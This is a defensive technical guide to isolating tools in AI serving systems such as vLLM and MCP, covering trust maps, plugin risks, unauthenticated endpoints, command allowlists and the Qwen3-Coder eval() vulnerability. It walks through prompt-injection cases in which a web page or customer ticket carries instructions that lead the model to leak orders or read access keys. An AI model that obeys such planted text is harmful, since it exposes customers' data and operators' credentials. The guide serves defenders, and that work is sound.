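# Isolation and trust boundaries for operator-supplied tools in AI serving systems

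## How a served model calls tools, and who controls each part

In tool calling, software runs other programs in response to a language model's output. The model itself only produces text, so the software around it has to open web pages or execute the code the model writes. The programs available to the model are called tools, and common examples are code interpreters, browsers and database lookups. The operator is the person or organisation that configures the model service and chooses its tools. The serving process is the trusted program that accepts requests, runs the model and returns its output.

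The serving process usually holds sensitive data, such as database passwords, keys for other services and many customers' conversations. Once it acts on text the model writes, anyone who can influence that text has some influence over what the process does. The extent of that influence depends on details of the tool-call cycle that are easy to miss from outside.

### One request, from question to answer

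vLLM's *Tool Calling*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source engine that serves language models, contains a small example. A user asks what the weather is like in San Francisco, and the application offers the model one tool, named get_weather.

The application sends the question to the serving process together with a definition of the tool. The definition gives the tool's name, a one-line description, and a schema, which formally states the arguments the tool takes. Here the arguments are a location, as text, and a unit, which must be Celsius or Fahrenheit. The user controls the question. Whoever wrote the application controls the definition, unless it came from a third party's tool, in which case the third party does.

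The serving process then combines the operator's instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's question into one prompt, which the model receives as a single stretch of text. vLLM includes the tool definitions even when a request forbids tool calls, unless the operator sets an option to leave them out.

Next the model writes a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives its arguments. In the example the arguments are "San Francisco, CA" and "fahrenheit". The model added California and Fahrenheit, which the user did not mention. That is harmless here, but the model also picks the value when the argument is a file path or a customer number, and anything in the prompt may have affected its choice.

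A tool-call parser turns this text into a structured request that other code can use. Depending on the settings, vLLM either constrains the model to generate arguments that fit the schema, or lets it write freely and extracts the call from the raw text afterwards. When the request names the tool to call, vLLM guarantees "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one", according to its documentation. Even if the schema requires a customer number to be a number, the call can contain one that doesn't belong to the customer who is asking.

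Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Either the operator's code or the provider's servers must then run the tool.

The tool's output goes back into the conversation, and the serving process builds a longer prompt from it. Who controls this output depends on the tool. A weather service controls its forecast, and a web page's author controls what a browser tool returns. A stranger's text can therefore enter the prompt without the user or the operator having read it.

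The model now writes either another tool call or its final answer. The user may see only the final answer, but the full record also includes the intermediate messages. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents, systems in which a model runs tools in a loop to reach a goal. It points out that the intermediate messages can contain sensitive data that nobody meant to show the user. Whether that data stays hidden depends on how the operator has set up the channel that delivers the reply.

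### Who runs the tool

The cycle above leaves open which machine executes get_weather, and for security this matters more than almost anything else about the tool.

With a client-run tool, the service returns the structured call to the application and stops. The application runs the tool, sends the result in a new request, and repeats this until the model stops calling tools. Anthropic says this is by far the most common case on its platform. With a service-run tool, the service executes the call itself and continues generating. Anthropic does this for web search, web page retrieval, code execution and a tool that searches for other tools. One request from the application may trigger several searches before the service responds.

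Anthropic publishes schemas for tools that run shell commands, edit files and control a desktop, and it trains its models to use them, but the operator's application still has to execute the calls. An operator who enables the shell tool therefore agrees to run model-written commands on the operator's own machine.

vLLM has the same division. As vLLM (2026) explained in a blog post, the engine hands "function" tools back to the client, while for tools on an external server it runs a loop of its own. The loop generates text, checks whether the model has requested a tool, calls the tool, appends the result to the conversation, turns the updated conversation into a new prompt, and starts again. It ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call or reaches a limit on the number of calls. All of this happens inside one request, so the client has no opportunity to inspect a call before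 it runs.

There are also two kinds of operator. One runs an engine such as vLLM on its own servers and is responsible for the engine, the parser, the tools and the network between them. The other configures a hosted service through its programming interface (API) and has no direct access to the machine that runs the model. It relies on the provider to isolate the tools that the service runs, and it cannot inspect that isolation directly.

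| | Client-run tool | Service-run tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator runs an engine** | The application that called the engine runs the tool. That application may belong to the operator or to a customer. | The tool runs on the operator's servers, or on an external tool server that the operator has connected. |
| **Operator configures a hosted API** | The operator's own application runs the tool. | The provider runs the tool, or calls a tool server that the operator has named. |

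Operators can easily confuse the two arrangements in the lower right cell. OpenAI's *Guide to Using the Responses API's MCP Tool* describes how an operator can add an outside tool server to the list of tools in a request. The provider manages the conversation, but the tool runs on that server, under whatever protections the server's owner has put in place.

The loop can also run outside the engine. EmbeddedLLM's *vLLM Responses* is a gateway that sits in front of an unmodified vLLM server and runs the tools itself. Aleph Alpha's *Tool Calling* documentation describes a similar split, in which a separate component connects to the tools and executes the calls.

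### The Model Context Protocol

Many of these outside tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard through which AI applications discover and call tools. The AI application, called the "host", creates one or more clients that connect to servers offering tools. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. According to the documentation index Context7's summary of the November 2025 revision, an MCP server can run either as a subprocess on the same machine or as an independent service reached over HTTP, the protocol of the web. The July 2026 revision removed sessions from the protocol, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes. A server that needs to keep state between calls now issues a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary tool argument. Because the model writes the text of these arguments, a handle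 does not prove that whoever presents it is entitled to it. The Model Context Protocol specification makes the host responsible for security policy and user consent, and the Model Context Protocol overview adds that the protocol does not dictate how applications use the model. MCP therefore gives operators a standard way to reach tools, but operators must still isolate those tools themselves.

### Why a tool call is untrusted input

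A trust boundary is where data or requests pass between parts of a system with different privileges, and where some code must check them. Web developers commonly draw one between a visitor's browser and their server. A served model needs another between the text it writes and the software that acts on that text.

This matters even when the user and the operator are both honest, because of prompt injection, in which the model follows text in a document, web page or tool result as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. Suppose a customer asks an assistant to summarise a supplier's web page, and the assistant also has a tool that looks up orders. Someone has added an instruction to the page for any AI system reading it to look up recent orders and include them in a link. The browser tool returns the page, the instruction enters the prompt, and the model may write a call to the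 order tool. That call has the correct format and comes from a legitimate conversation.

The underlying weakness is that trusted and untrusted data share a prompt. Pirch and colleagues found this in all four open-source agents they examined: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. These are personal assistants that run in an environment the user controls, so their specific failures may not occur in a service with many customers. Mixing trusted and untrusted data does occur there, because it follows from the tool-calling cycle.

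Operators often respond by adding a line to the prompt that tells the model to ignore such instructions. This may help, but Pirch and colleagues note that only the model applies this line, and that later text can override it. They propose treating the model the way an operating system treats a user, as an untrusted actor whose requests go through a mediator that can refuse them. In a serving system, that mediator is the tool broker, the trusted component that checks a tool call and passes it to the tool.

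Another reason to check tool calls is that models make mistakes, and a check that stops an injected call will often stop these too. According to vLLM, arguments may occasionally be malformed or violate the schema without constrained generation, and smaller Llama models frequently fail to write tool calls in the correct format.

### Older ideas that apply here

For about fifty years, computer security has dealt with programs that act on untrusted requests, and most of the defences for tool calling come from that work.

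The principle of least privilege holds that every program and every user should operate with the fewest privileges the job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes it among its design principles. An airline reservation agent, for example, needs to make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but he does not need a list of everyone on the flight, so the system should not give him one. Similarly, a tool that reports the status of an order needs permission to read orders but not to change them.

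Privilege separation applies this principle inside a single program. The developer splits the program so that the part handling untrusted input has few rights and a small trusted part holds the rest. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman did this to OpenSSH, a remote login program, in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003). An unprivileged child process handles the network traffic. When it needs something privileged, it sends a request to a small "monitor" process, which checks whether that request is permitted at that stage of the login. For example, the child never receives the server's private key and has to request signatures from the monitor.

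After the split, about two thirds of the code, counting third-party libraries, ran without special privileges. The change altered roughly 2% of the existing lines, added about three thousand new ones, and had no significant effect on speed. The authors reviewed earlier security holes in OpenSSH and concluded that the design would have contained them, including one in an outside compression library that no audit of OpenSSH's own code could have found. They also identified two remaining problems. An attacker who takes over the child can still try to exploit the monitor through malformed requests, so the interface between them needs careful auditing. Privilege separation alone also does not stop the child from opening network connections. Both problems also apply when the untrusted part is a tool or a parser.

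A confused deputy is a program that is induced to use its legitimate rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gives the original case, a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had the right to write there, so the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

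In Hardy's analysis, the compiler went wrong because it had authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and no way to indicate which one it was using. No part of it was faulty when its programmers wrote it. A tool can easily end up in the same position. If an order-lookup tool connects to the database through an account that can read every customer's orders, a tool call containing somebody else's order number will succeed. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make such cases far more common. The mechanism is the one Hardy described, but the prediction is a security vendor's forecast, not a measurement.

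Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a confused deputy problem in which an attacker causes a server to fetch a network address that the attacker could not reach directly. For example, a web-fetching tool inside a company's network may be able to open internal administration pages that are closed to the public. If an outsider can get the address of one of those pages into a tool call, by prompt injection or just by asking, the tool may fetch the page and return it.

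Hardy's remedy was the capability, which in security means a token or handle that grants a specific right over a specific object. Saltzer and Schroeder define it as "an unforgeable ticket". Under this scheme the compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would have to supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over. OpenSSH does something similar when a user needs a terminal: the monitor opens it and passes the child a handle to that terminal alone. An order-lookup tool could likewise receive, for each conversation, a token that covers one customer's orders. (MCP uses the same word differently. A "capability" in the Model Context Protocol specification is a feature that a client or server declares it supports, and it grants no rights over anything.)

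Hardy argued that capabilities must be the foundation of a system, and that adding them to traditional mechanisms sometimes combined the disadvantages of both. His evidence is largely his own experience with a capability-based operating system built by the company he worked for. Operators today mostly have to add capabilities to traditional mechanisms anyway, because their tools run on ordinary operating systems and databases. Even a well-designed token can only prevent a model that follows an injected instruction from reaching another customer's orders, not from misusing the orders that the token covers.

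## Mapping trust and deciding where each tool runs

A trust map lists each component of a system, who can influence its input, what rights it has, and what an attacker would gain by taking it over. An operator should draw one before choosing protections, because a tool's position in the system determines much of the damage it can do.

The running example in this section is a company with 200 support staff. It uses vLLM on its own server to run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Staff log in to an internal chat application, which passes their questions to vLLM. The model has two tools. One is a Python interpreter, which staff use for jobs such as adding up refunds from a spreadsheet. The other is a ticket lookup, which reads customers' support requests from a database.

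### A trust map for the support service

| Component | Who can influence its input | Its rights | What a takeover would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chat application** | The 200 staff | Manages logins, stores conversations, sends requests to vLLM | Every stored conversation, and the ability to act as any member of staff |
| **vLLM serving process** | The chat application, the model, both tools, and anyone else who can reach its network ports | Holds the model, the prompts in progress and its own credentials, and connects to the tools | All current conversations, those credentials, and access to both tools |
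| **Model** | The operator, the staff, and any customer whose ticket enters the prompt | None of its own, since it can only request tool calls | Every call that the tool broker would allow |
| **Tool-call parser** | The model | The same as the serving process, because it runs inside it | The same as the serving process |
| **Tool broker** | The parser, and through it the model | Starts interpreter jobs and ticket lookups | Both tools |
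| **Python interpreter** | The model, and staff who upload files | Whatever its sandbox permits | The files in the sandbox, and any machine it can reach |
| **Ticket lookup** | The model, which picks the ticket number, and customers, who write the tickets | Reads the ticket database | Every ticket that its database account can read |
| **Plugins, packages and configuration files** | Anyone who can install software or edit files on the server | The same as the serving process | The same as the serving process |

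The rights column should record what the configuration permits, which is often more than the component needs. For example, the ticket lookup needs only one ticket at a time, but if its database account can read the whole table, a takeover exposes the whole table.

The map includes customers even though none of them has an account. When a staff member asks the model to summarise a ticket, the lookup puts the customer's words into the prompt, and a prompt injection in those words may affect the code the model next writes for the interpreter.

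The rows that need the most attention are those where outsiders influence the input and the rights are broad. The parser is one, because it has all the rights of the serving process and reads text that the model wrote. A flaw in it could expose everything in that row. The interpreter is another, because it runs code that the model wrote, and the operator should plan as if an attacker already controls it.

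The company may later spread the model over several machines using Ray, a program that distributes work across a cluster. vLLM's *Security*, its main security documentation page, treats the entire Ray cluster as a single trust domain, in which anyone who can run code is as trusted as the main server. In one of its Ray-based setups, vLLM also copies almost all of the main server's environment variables to the other machines by default. These are named settings that the operating system passes to a program, and they often include access keys. The company therefore should not run interpreter jobs on that cluster, even on idle machines.

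### Who can reach the server

vLLM checks the API key, a secret string that a client sends with each request, only for addresses whose path begins with /v1, /v2, /inference or /cohere. The same server offers many other paths, so the chat application may not be the only outside influence on vLLM, even though only it has the key. The vLLM project warns operators not to rely on the key alone.

One of the unprotected paths, /invocations, gives access to the same model functions as the protected ones. Other unprotected paths let a caller pause the server, cancel requests in progress or update the model's weights. If operators switch on a development mode, the server adds a path that can run arbitrary internal procedures on the engine.

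In the running example, any laptop on the office network that can reach the server's port could therefore use the model without logging in, or stop it for everyone. Code in the Python interpreter could do the same if its sandbox allows the connection, and vLLM's demonstration interpreter runs in a container with no network isolation by default.

vLLM recommends putting a reverse proxy in front of the server. This is a separate program that receives all requests and forwards only those for paths on an allowlist. The company may need to list only one, such as /v1/responses. It also needs a firewall, because the HTTP port is not always the only open one. PyTorch, the machine-learning library underneath vLLM, can open a port on every network interface even when the model runs on a single machine, and it accepts connections there without any checks. An optional interface called gRPC has its own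 port and no authentication either.

These measures control who reaches the server, but they don't separate the people who use it. vLLM provides no isolation between tenants in the same server process and recommends running a separate instance for each tenant. The company can reasonably treat its support staff as one tenant. If the personnel department also wants to use the model for confidential cases, it should have its own instance.

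### Checking the map for gaps

A table like the one above is easy to leave incomplete, because the operator tends to list only the parts they were already thinking about. A published classification can serve as a check. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, surveyed research on AI agents and sorted it by five boundaries:

- The **user-agent** boundary concerns whether a user's input remains a request or gains the authority of the operator's instructions.
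- The **agent-tool** boundary concerns how the model gets access to outside tools, including the descriptions it reads and the results it receives.
- The **agent-execution** boundary is where a decision becomes a real action, such as running code or submitting a form.
- The **agent-agent** boundary concerns messages and shared memory between several agents.
- The **system-environment** boundary concerns outside content, such as web pages, emails and retrieved documents, which should remain information and not become commands.

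In the support service, staff questions cross the user-agent boundary, tool descriptions and results cross the agent-tool boundary, and the interpreter's code crosses the agent-execution boundary. Customers' tickets come from the environment. The service has only one agent, so nothing crosses the agent-agent boundary. If the company adds a second model to review the first one's replies, the table will need new rows.

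Jing and colleagues give each interface a contract that limits trust, authority, capability and state. Data that crosses the interface causes a violation only if it exceeds one of these limits. When a failure passes through several boundaries, they assign it to the earliest one that it violated.

Suppose a customer's ticket contains a hidden instruction, the model follows it, and the resulting code reads an access key. By this rule, the failure began at the system-environment boundary, where the model treated text in the ticket as an instruction. The rule helps explain what went wrong, but not where the company should put its defences. No known method reliably stops a model from following instructions in a ticket, but an operator can use ordinary operating-system controls to keep access keys out of the interpreter's sandbox. Jing and colleagues themselves note that robustness at one interface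 does not guarantee that the whole system is safe.

The classification also has gaps when an operator uses it this way, which it was not designed for. All five boundaries surround the agent, so none of them obviously covers vLLM's unprotected paths, a plugin that arrives with a software package, a configuration file that the wrong person can edit, or the separation between two tenants on one server. An operator has to add an administrative boundary and a tenant boundary to the five.

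Once the map is complete, the operator can decide whether to run each tool inside the serving process, as a child process on the same machine, on a separate tool server, or on a hosted platform.

### Tools inside the serving process

vLLM can load additional code, called plugins, from other Python packages. A plugin is a tempting place for a small in-house tool because it doesn't need a second service. However, it runs in the same memory as the engine, and Python puts no barrier between pieces of code in one process. A faulty or malicious plugin can read any prompt or credential that the process holds.

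General plugins can change the engine itself. vLLM (2025) described them in a blog post as a way to override parts of the engine without maintaining a modified copy of its source code. As vLLM's short example shows, a Python package registers a plugin by declaring an entry point, a label in the package's metadata that other programs can search for. When vLLM starts, it searches the installed packages for this label, imports each plugin it finds and runs its function, including in every worker process.

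By default, vLLM loads every general plugin it finds without requiring approval, unless the operator has set the `VLLM_PLUGINS` variable, according to the plugin loader's source code. Installing a package can therefore be enough to give its author all the rights of the serving process. The operator may not have chosen the package, since installing one Python package often installs others it depends on.

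Endpoint plugins add new paths to the HTTP server, and vLLM loads only those the operator names in VLLM_PLUGINS. vLLM's *Endpoint Plugins* explains that code for a new path can reach the engine and call procedures on its workers, so operators must treat these plugins as part of the server's trusted code. The default is stricter than for general plugins because endpoint plugins are exposed to the network, but general plugins are not necessarily safer.

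An endpoint plugin can also silently replace a core function, such as the one that handles chat requests, because vLLM does not check for conflicting paths and the path attached later takes precedence. If a plugin's path falls outside the four protected prefixes, it has no authentication unless the plugin provides its own. vLLM suggests reviewing the server's full list of paths after startup.

VLLM_PLUGINS controls both groups. Once an operator sets it, vLLM loads only plugins on the list, general or otherwise. If the value is empty, no plugin matches and vLLM loads none. The company in the example needs no plugins, so it should set the empty value and not leave the variable unset. (If its server depends on a plugin to support unusual hardware, it will have to name that one.)

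An operator might also consider using a plugin as a safeguard, such as a filter for tool calls. If a plugin fails to load, vLLM logs the error and starts anyway, so the service would appear to work normally without the filter.

vLLM's demonstration tools also run partly inside the serving process. They come from a separate package called gpt-oss, and the operator has to enable them. The browser tool is a Python object that vLLM imports into its own process, where it reads the key for a commercial search service from the environment. Its code therefore handles web pages written by strangers in the same memory as everyone's prompts. The Python tool is better separated, because the code the model writes runs in a Docker container, and only a thin wrapper runs inside vLLM. Docker is a widely used program for running software in containers, which package a program with its files and partly separate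 it from the rest of the machine.

Even so, vLLM describes the Python tool as a reference implementation and suggests that operators build a stricter sandbox for production. Operators can also remove the container. An automated answer in a vLLM forum thread, *MCP tool-server OpenAI responses API*, mentions a setting that avoids Docker and has a value beginning with "dangerously". A forum bot is weak evidence for how the software behaves, but an operator who finds such a setting in a configuration file should assume that model-written code is running directly on the server.

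Very few tools should run inside the serving process. A function that returns today's date can, because it takes no outside input and needs no permissions. Anything that opens files, contacts a network or parses complicated data should run somewhere else.

### Tools as child processes

A serving process can also start a tool as a child process on the same machine. The child has its own memory, so it can crash without bringing down the server. But it normally inherits its parent's user account, environment variables, and access to files and networks. Privilege separation worked in OpenSSH because its developers took such rights away from the child.

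The shared user account is a serious problem with vLLM, which keeps compiled code and other files in cache directories and loads them without checking whether anyone has altered them. Some of the file formats can contain executable code, so vLLM warns that anyone who can write to these directories may be able to run code in the server. A child process under the same account normally can write there. On Linux, it may also be able to read the environment variables of the user's other processes, so cleaning the child's own environment may not hide the server's credentials from it.

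A tool that runs as a child process must at least have its own user account, a minimal environment and no access to the server's files. Most operators will also want a sandbox around it.

MCP's STDIO transport supports this arrangement. The host application runs a command to start the tool server as a child process, then exchanges messages with it through its standard input and output. EmbeddedLLM, whose gateway runs tools on behalf of a vLLM server, gives an example configuration file in which one entry launches a file-access tool by command and another connects to a remote server using a secret token. Anyone who can edit such a file can choose what the gateway executes, and anyone who can read it can obtain the token, so no tool should be able to read or edit it.

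EmbeddedLLM also points out that operators can usually copy entries from another MCP client's configuration. But a copied entry may be meant for a personal computer, where a tool with access to the owner's files is less of a concern than on a shared server.

### The dispute over STDIO

In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that the STDIO transport was a systemic vulnerability in MCP. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, OX's researchers began with GPT Researcher, an open-source application that let users configure their own STDIO tool server, including the command and its arguments. They found that the application's server would execute any operating-system command a user entered. If the command did not start a working tool server, the user saw an error message, but the command had already run.

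The researchers first suspected LangChain, a popular library that GPT Researcher uses to connect to MCP. They then traced the behaviour to Anthropic's original MCP code. OX Security says it ran commands on six live services belonging to companies with paying customers, made more than 30 disclosures, and produced ten CVEs rated high or critical.

LangChain and Anthropic replied that this was "expected behavior". Anthropic said it was not a valid vulnerability because it requires a change to a file, which the user can approve or deny. Anthropic later updated its security policy to say that developers should use STDIO adapters with caution and are responsible for securing their own code. OX Security objected that tens of thousands of developers, most of whom are not security specialists, cannot each be expected to discover and fix the same problem.

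The two sides largely agree on what the code does, and Anthropic is right about its purpose. A transport that starts a local program has to execute a command, and the library cannot determine who wrote that command. The error was in GPT Researcher, which let its users fill in a field that only the server's owner should control.

But Anthropic's reply describes a person approving a change on their own computer. That safeguard is missing when a user enters a command on a website and someone else's server runs it. The ten CVEs also suggest that this was more than one developer's mistake, and a safer default in the shared library would have protected many applications. OX Security's larger claims deserve more caution. Its figure of up to 200,000 servers at risk is a security vendor's estimate of exposure, not a count of servers that attackers have compromised.

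Whichever side is right, the command that starts a tool server is code and should come only from the operator's own deployment files, never from a user, a tenant, a request or the model.

EmbeddedLLM's gateway follows this division. A request can name a tool server that the operator has configured or give the URL of a remote one. EmbeddedLLM's *MCP Integration (Built-in MCP + Remote MCP)* describes no way for a request to supply a command. vLLM's own tool-server code avoids the problem because it connects to tool servers over the network and does not start them.

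### Command allowlists

Some software tries to make STDIO safer by restricting which commands it will run. One example is vllm-mlx, a separate project that serves models using Apple's MLX framework. Its *vllm_mlx.mcp.security* module checks each command against an allowlist of 20 programs before starting a tool server.

Ten of the 20 are specific MCP tool servers, such as those for GitHub and Slack. The other ten are general-purpose programs: Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript), Docker, and several package managers, which download and install software. Because the list permits Python, it allows any code that someone can write in Python.

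The project's developers knew this and added rules about arguments. The module rejects the options that let Python, Node.js or the package runner npx run code given directly on the command line. It also rejects characters that shells use to chain commands, paths that lead outside a directory, and changes to environment variables that affect which code a program loads.

These rules would stop some crude attacks and many accidents. They do not stop an approved interpreter from running a file, or a package manager from fetching a package that an attacker has published. The rules for specific programs cover only Python, Node.js and npx, not Docker, pip or uv. Docker is the most worrying omission, because a user who can start containers with any options can usually gain administrator rights over the machine. The allowlist also compares only the program's file name, so a program called "python"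 passes that check even if it is not the one the operator installed.

The allowlist is this broad because developers commonly distribute MCP servers as packages, which users start through a package runner. The example in vllm-mlx's *examples.mcp_tool_use* uses npx to start a file-access server from a package name, without specifying a version. An allowlist that excluded npx would block the project's own example.

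It is safer to allow complete launch definitions than to allow program names alone. The operator specifies the program's full path, the exact package version and every argument, and users can select an entry but not change it. The vllm-mlx list is still useful for checking configuration files that the operator has written, but it does not make commands from untrusted people safe to run.

The same module contains a class called ToolSandbox, whose name could mislead an operator. It filters tool calls by name and by patterns in their arguments, limits how often they run, and keeps a log. It doesn't restrict which files or networks the tool's process can use once a call passes the filter, so a tool behind it still needs a real sandbox.

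### Separate tool servers

A separate tool server is a service that the serving process contacts over a network. It can run under another user account, in another container or on another machine, and it can hold credentials that the serving process never receives. An attacker who takes over the tool doesn't automatically control the serving process, because the two exchange only messages.

vLLM supports this through its tool-server option, which is off by default. The operator supplies a list of addresses, separated by commas, when starting the engine. In an earlier release's source code, vLLM contacts each address in turn, asks the server for its name, instructions and tools, and stores the resulting description under that name. It keeps a second list that matches each name to an address.

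When the model calls a tool, vLLM looks up the tool's name in a list of addresses, connects to the matching one, and sends the call. Because the list is fixed at startup, neither a user nor the model can add an address through a request, which removes one route to server-side request forgery.

Unlike vLLM, the MCP client in Pydantic's agent library requests a fresh tool list from the server and keeps no stored copy, because the tools might change. With vLLM's approach, a tool server cannot change its description while the engine is running, but it can still change what the tool does.

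Several details of vLLM's code matter when an operator sets this up:

Each tool server reports its own name, and vLLM does not verify it. If two servers report the same name, the earlier code keeps the first server's address but replaces its description with the second server's. vLLM logs a warning that it is ignoring the duplicate, even though it uses the duplicate's description. The model then reads the second server's instructions, but its calls go to the first. In the running example, an outside tool server that called itself "tickets" could write the instructions that the model follows when it uses the company's real ticket lookup. Even without an attacker, the model may send arguments that don't match what the real tool expects.

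**Session headers.** With each connection, vLLM sends a session identifier in a header, a labelled field in the HTTP request. The calling code can add headers, and one with the same label replaces vLLM's value. The ticket lookup should therefore not treat the identifier as proof of who is asking. According to vLLM, the engine also creates a new identifier for each request, so the identifier alone does not show which of the 200 staff sent the question.

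**Encryption.** The earlier code adds "http://" before every address, so it connects without encryption. Anyone who can intercept traffic between the two machines can read or change calls and results. The company should keep both machines on a private network or route the connection through an encrypted tunnel.

**Tool selection.** A client's request can list the tools it wants from a tool server. A request without a list allows all of the server's tools, as vLLM's *OpenAI Responses Client With Mcp Tools* shows. Since the client writes the request, the list can't limit a client that the operator doesn't trust. The tool server should therefore offer only the tools that the service needs.

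In newer source code, vLLM has moved this module and added a way to restrict which tools appear in a description, but it keeps the lookup by name and the option to pass in headers. To find out how an installed version handles duplicate names, an operator can start it with two test servers that report the same name. Until that test has passed, the operator should check for duplicates before startup and refuse to launch if there are any.

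A separate server can also check the calls that the chat application doesn't see when vLLM runs the tool loop. The company could give vLLM the address of only one tool server, the broker, which would check each call and forward it to the interpreter or the ticket lookup. Those two tools would accept connections only from the broker. Alternatively, the chat application could run the loop and use vLLM only to generate text. The application already holds the staff's logins, so it could more easily attach the right identity to each call, but it would also have to act as the broker and hold the extra rights that role involves.

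EmbeddedLLM's gateway starts one internal process to manage MCP connections. The process listens only on the local machine, and all of the gateway's workers share it. This keeps the connections out of the workers, but an attacker who took over the shared process would affect every worker's tools.

Unlike vLLM's static list, the gateway can also accept a tool server's address in a request. By default it requires an encrypted connection for such addresses, and it refuses names for the local machine and numeric addresses. It does not require encryption for servers that the operator has configured. The company has only two tools and knows where both are, so it has no reason to let requests supply addresses.

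### Hosted platforms

An operator can also have a provider run the tool. The code the model writes then runs on the provider's machines, so an attacker who escapes the sandbox would not reach the operator's server that way. The provider probably also has more experience with isolation than a support company does. But the operator cannot inspect that isolation, and has to send the provider everything the tool needs.

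Some providers have begun to separate the model from its tools. Jing and colleagues cite Anthropic's Managed Agents (2026) as an example of a wider trend they describe as decoupling "the brain from the hands", which means separating the part of the system that decides what to do from the part that does it. They list it alongside research proposals for privilege separation, and argue that agents become safer when the system's structure enforces boundaries, rather than instructions in a prompt. The principle is sound, but an operator cannot infer from a provider's adoption of it how strong the barrier is in practice.

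It can also be hard to tell who runs a hosted tool. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, offers models from several developers through one service. According to its *How to Use Server-Side Tools*, DigitalOcean itself hosts web search, knowledge-base retrieval and connections to MCP servers. It passes other tools through to the model's developer, including those for shell commands, text editing and computer use.

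Web page retrieval belongs to both groups because DigitalOcean runs it for most models but passes it through to Anthropic for Anthropic's models. Switching models may therefore change which company fetches the pages and learns what staff are reading, even if the operator doesn't edit the tool's settings.

A tool can be "passed through" without the developer running it. The passed-through tools include function calling, which covers calls that the operator's own application defines. The operator's application also has to execute the commands for Anthropic's shell tool, so an operator who assumes a "server-side" shell tool runs on a distant server could end up running model-written commands on their own machine.

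Before using a hosted tool, the operator should find out which company's machine runs it, what data that machine receives, and whether either changes with the model. The trust map should include these answers and show the provider as a separate component.

### Placing the two tools

| Placement | What separates the tool from the serving process | What an attacker gains by taking over the tool | Suitable for |
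|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside the serving process** | Nothing | Everything the serving process holds | Simple trusted functions with no outside input |
| **Child process** | Separate memory, plus any restrictions the operator adds | By default, the files and credentials available to the server's user account | Reviewed programs with their own user account and a sandbox |
| **Separate tool server** | A network connection, and a different account, container or machine | The tool's own data and credentials, and anything it can reach on the network | Tools that hold credentials or run model-written code |
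| **Hosted platform** | The provider's isolation, which the operator cannot inspect | The data sent to the tool, and any access the operator has given it | Model-written code that does not need internal systems |

The company should run the ticket lookup as a small separate service, because the lookup requires a database password that the serving process does not otherwise need. A hosted platform would be a poor choice, since the company would have to open its ticket database to an outside connection.

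The interpreter could run on a hosted platform if the company is willing to send its spreadsheets there. Otherwise it should run in a sandbox on a separate machine from vLLM. The interpreter and the lookup should run under separate accounts at the very least, and preferably on separate machines. Putting both on one tool server would save effort, but code in the interpreter might then be able to read the lookup's database password.

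Compared with running everything on one server, this arrangement gives the company two more services to maintain, and each tool call has to cross a network. In return, the interpreter's row in the trust map becomes much shorter. An attacker who takes over the interpreter gets the files that staff have uploaded for the current job, but not the ticket database, the serving process or its credentials, provided that the attacker can't escape the sandbox and the sandbox's network access is limited.

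## Reading the model's tool call without executing it

The tool-call parser is one of the riskiest components in the company's trust map. To turn the model's text into a structured request, it must decide whether "48213" is a number or a string, and whether "[1, 2]" is a list. Python has several convenient functions for these conversions, but some of them execute the text as code.

A sandbox around the tool does not protect against a parser that uses one of these functions, because the damage happens in the serving process before any tool has started.

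### The flaw in vLLM's Qwen3-Coder parser

Models write tool calls in different formats, so vLLM has separate parsers for different model families. In July 2025, the project added one for Qwen3-Coder, a family of coding models. These models write each argument as plain text between tags similar to those in a web page. The parser therefore looked up each argument's type in the tool definition and converted the text to match.

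If the parser did not recognise the type, it tried to read the value as JSON. If that failed too, it passed the value to eval(), according to the security company Miggo's analysis, *CVE-2025-9141*. Python's eval() function evaluates text as a Python expression and returns the result. It returns 4 for "2 + 2", but it can also run an expression that deletes files, using the rights of the process that called it.

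OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists three conditions for reaching this code. The operator must have enabled automatic tool calling and selected the qwen3_coder parser, and the tool definition must leave an argument's type undefined or give one that the parser does not recognise. The first two are ordinary settings for anyone using this model with tools. The third depends on the tool definition, which the client sends with each request in vLLM's chat interface. A user with a valid key could therefore meet it without the operator making any mistake.

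The flaw scored 8.8 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141*, Red Hat did not rate it critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. That requirement offers less protection when a service reads text from outsiders. If one of the service's own tools had an untyped argument, a customer without a login might have influenced the text that reached eval() by submitting a ticket. The advisories do not describe such an attack, but prompt injection makes it plausible.

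The flaw affected vLLM 0.10.0 and 0.10.1. The project released the fix in version 0.10.1.1 on 20 August 2025, the day the flaw became public, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-9141*. A later copy of the parser on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, *qwen3coder_tool_parser.py*, tries JSON first and then Python's `ast.literal_eval()`, which accepts literal values such as numbers, strings and lists but rejects function calls. Very large or deeply nested input can still use up memory, so the input needs a size limit.

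Operators can also load their own parser as a plugin. Upgrading vLLM does not change the plugin, so they need to search it for eval() themselves.

### Other inputs that became code

Serving engines read several other inputs that look like data, and developers have made similar mistakes with them.

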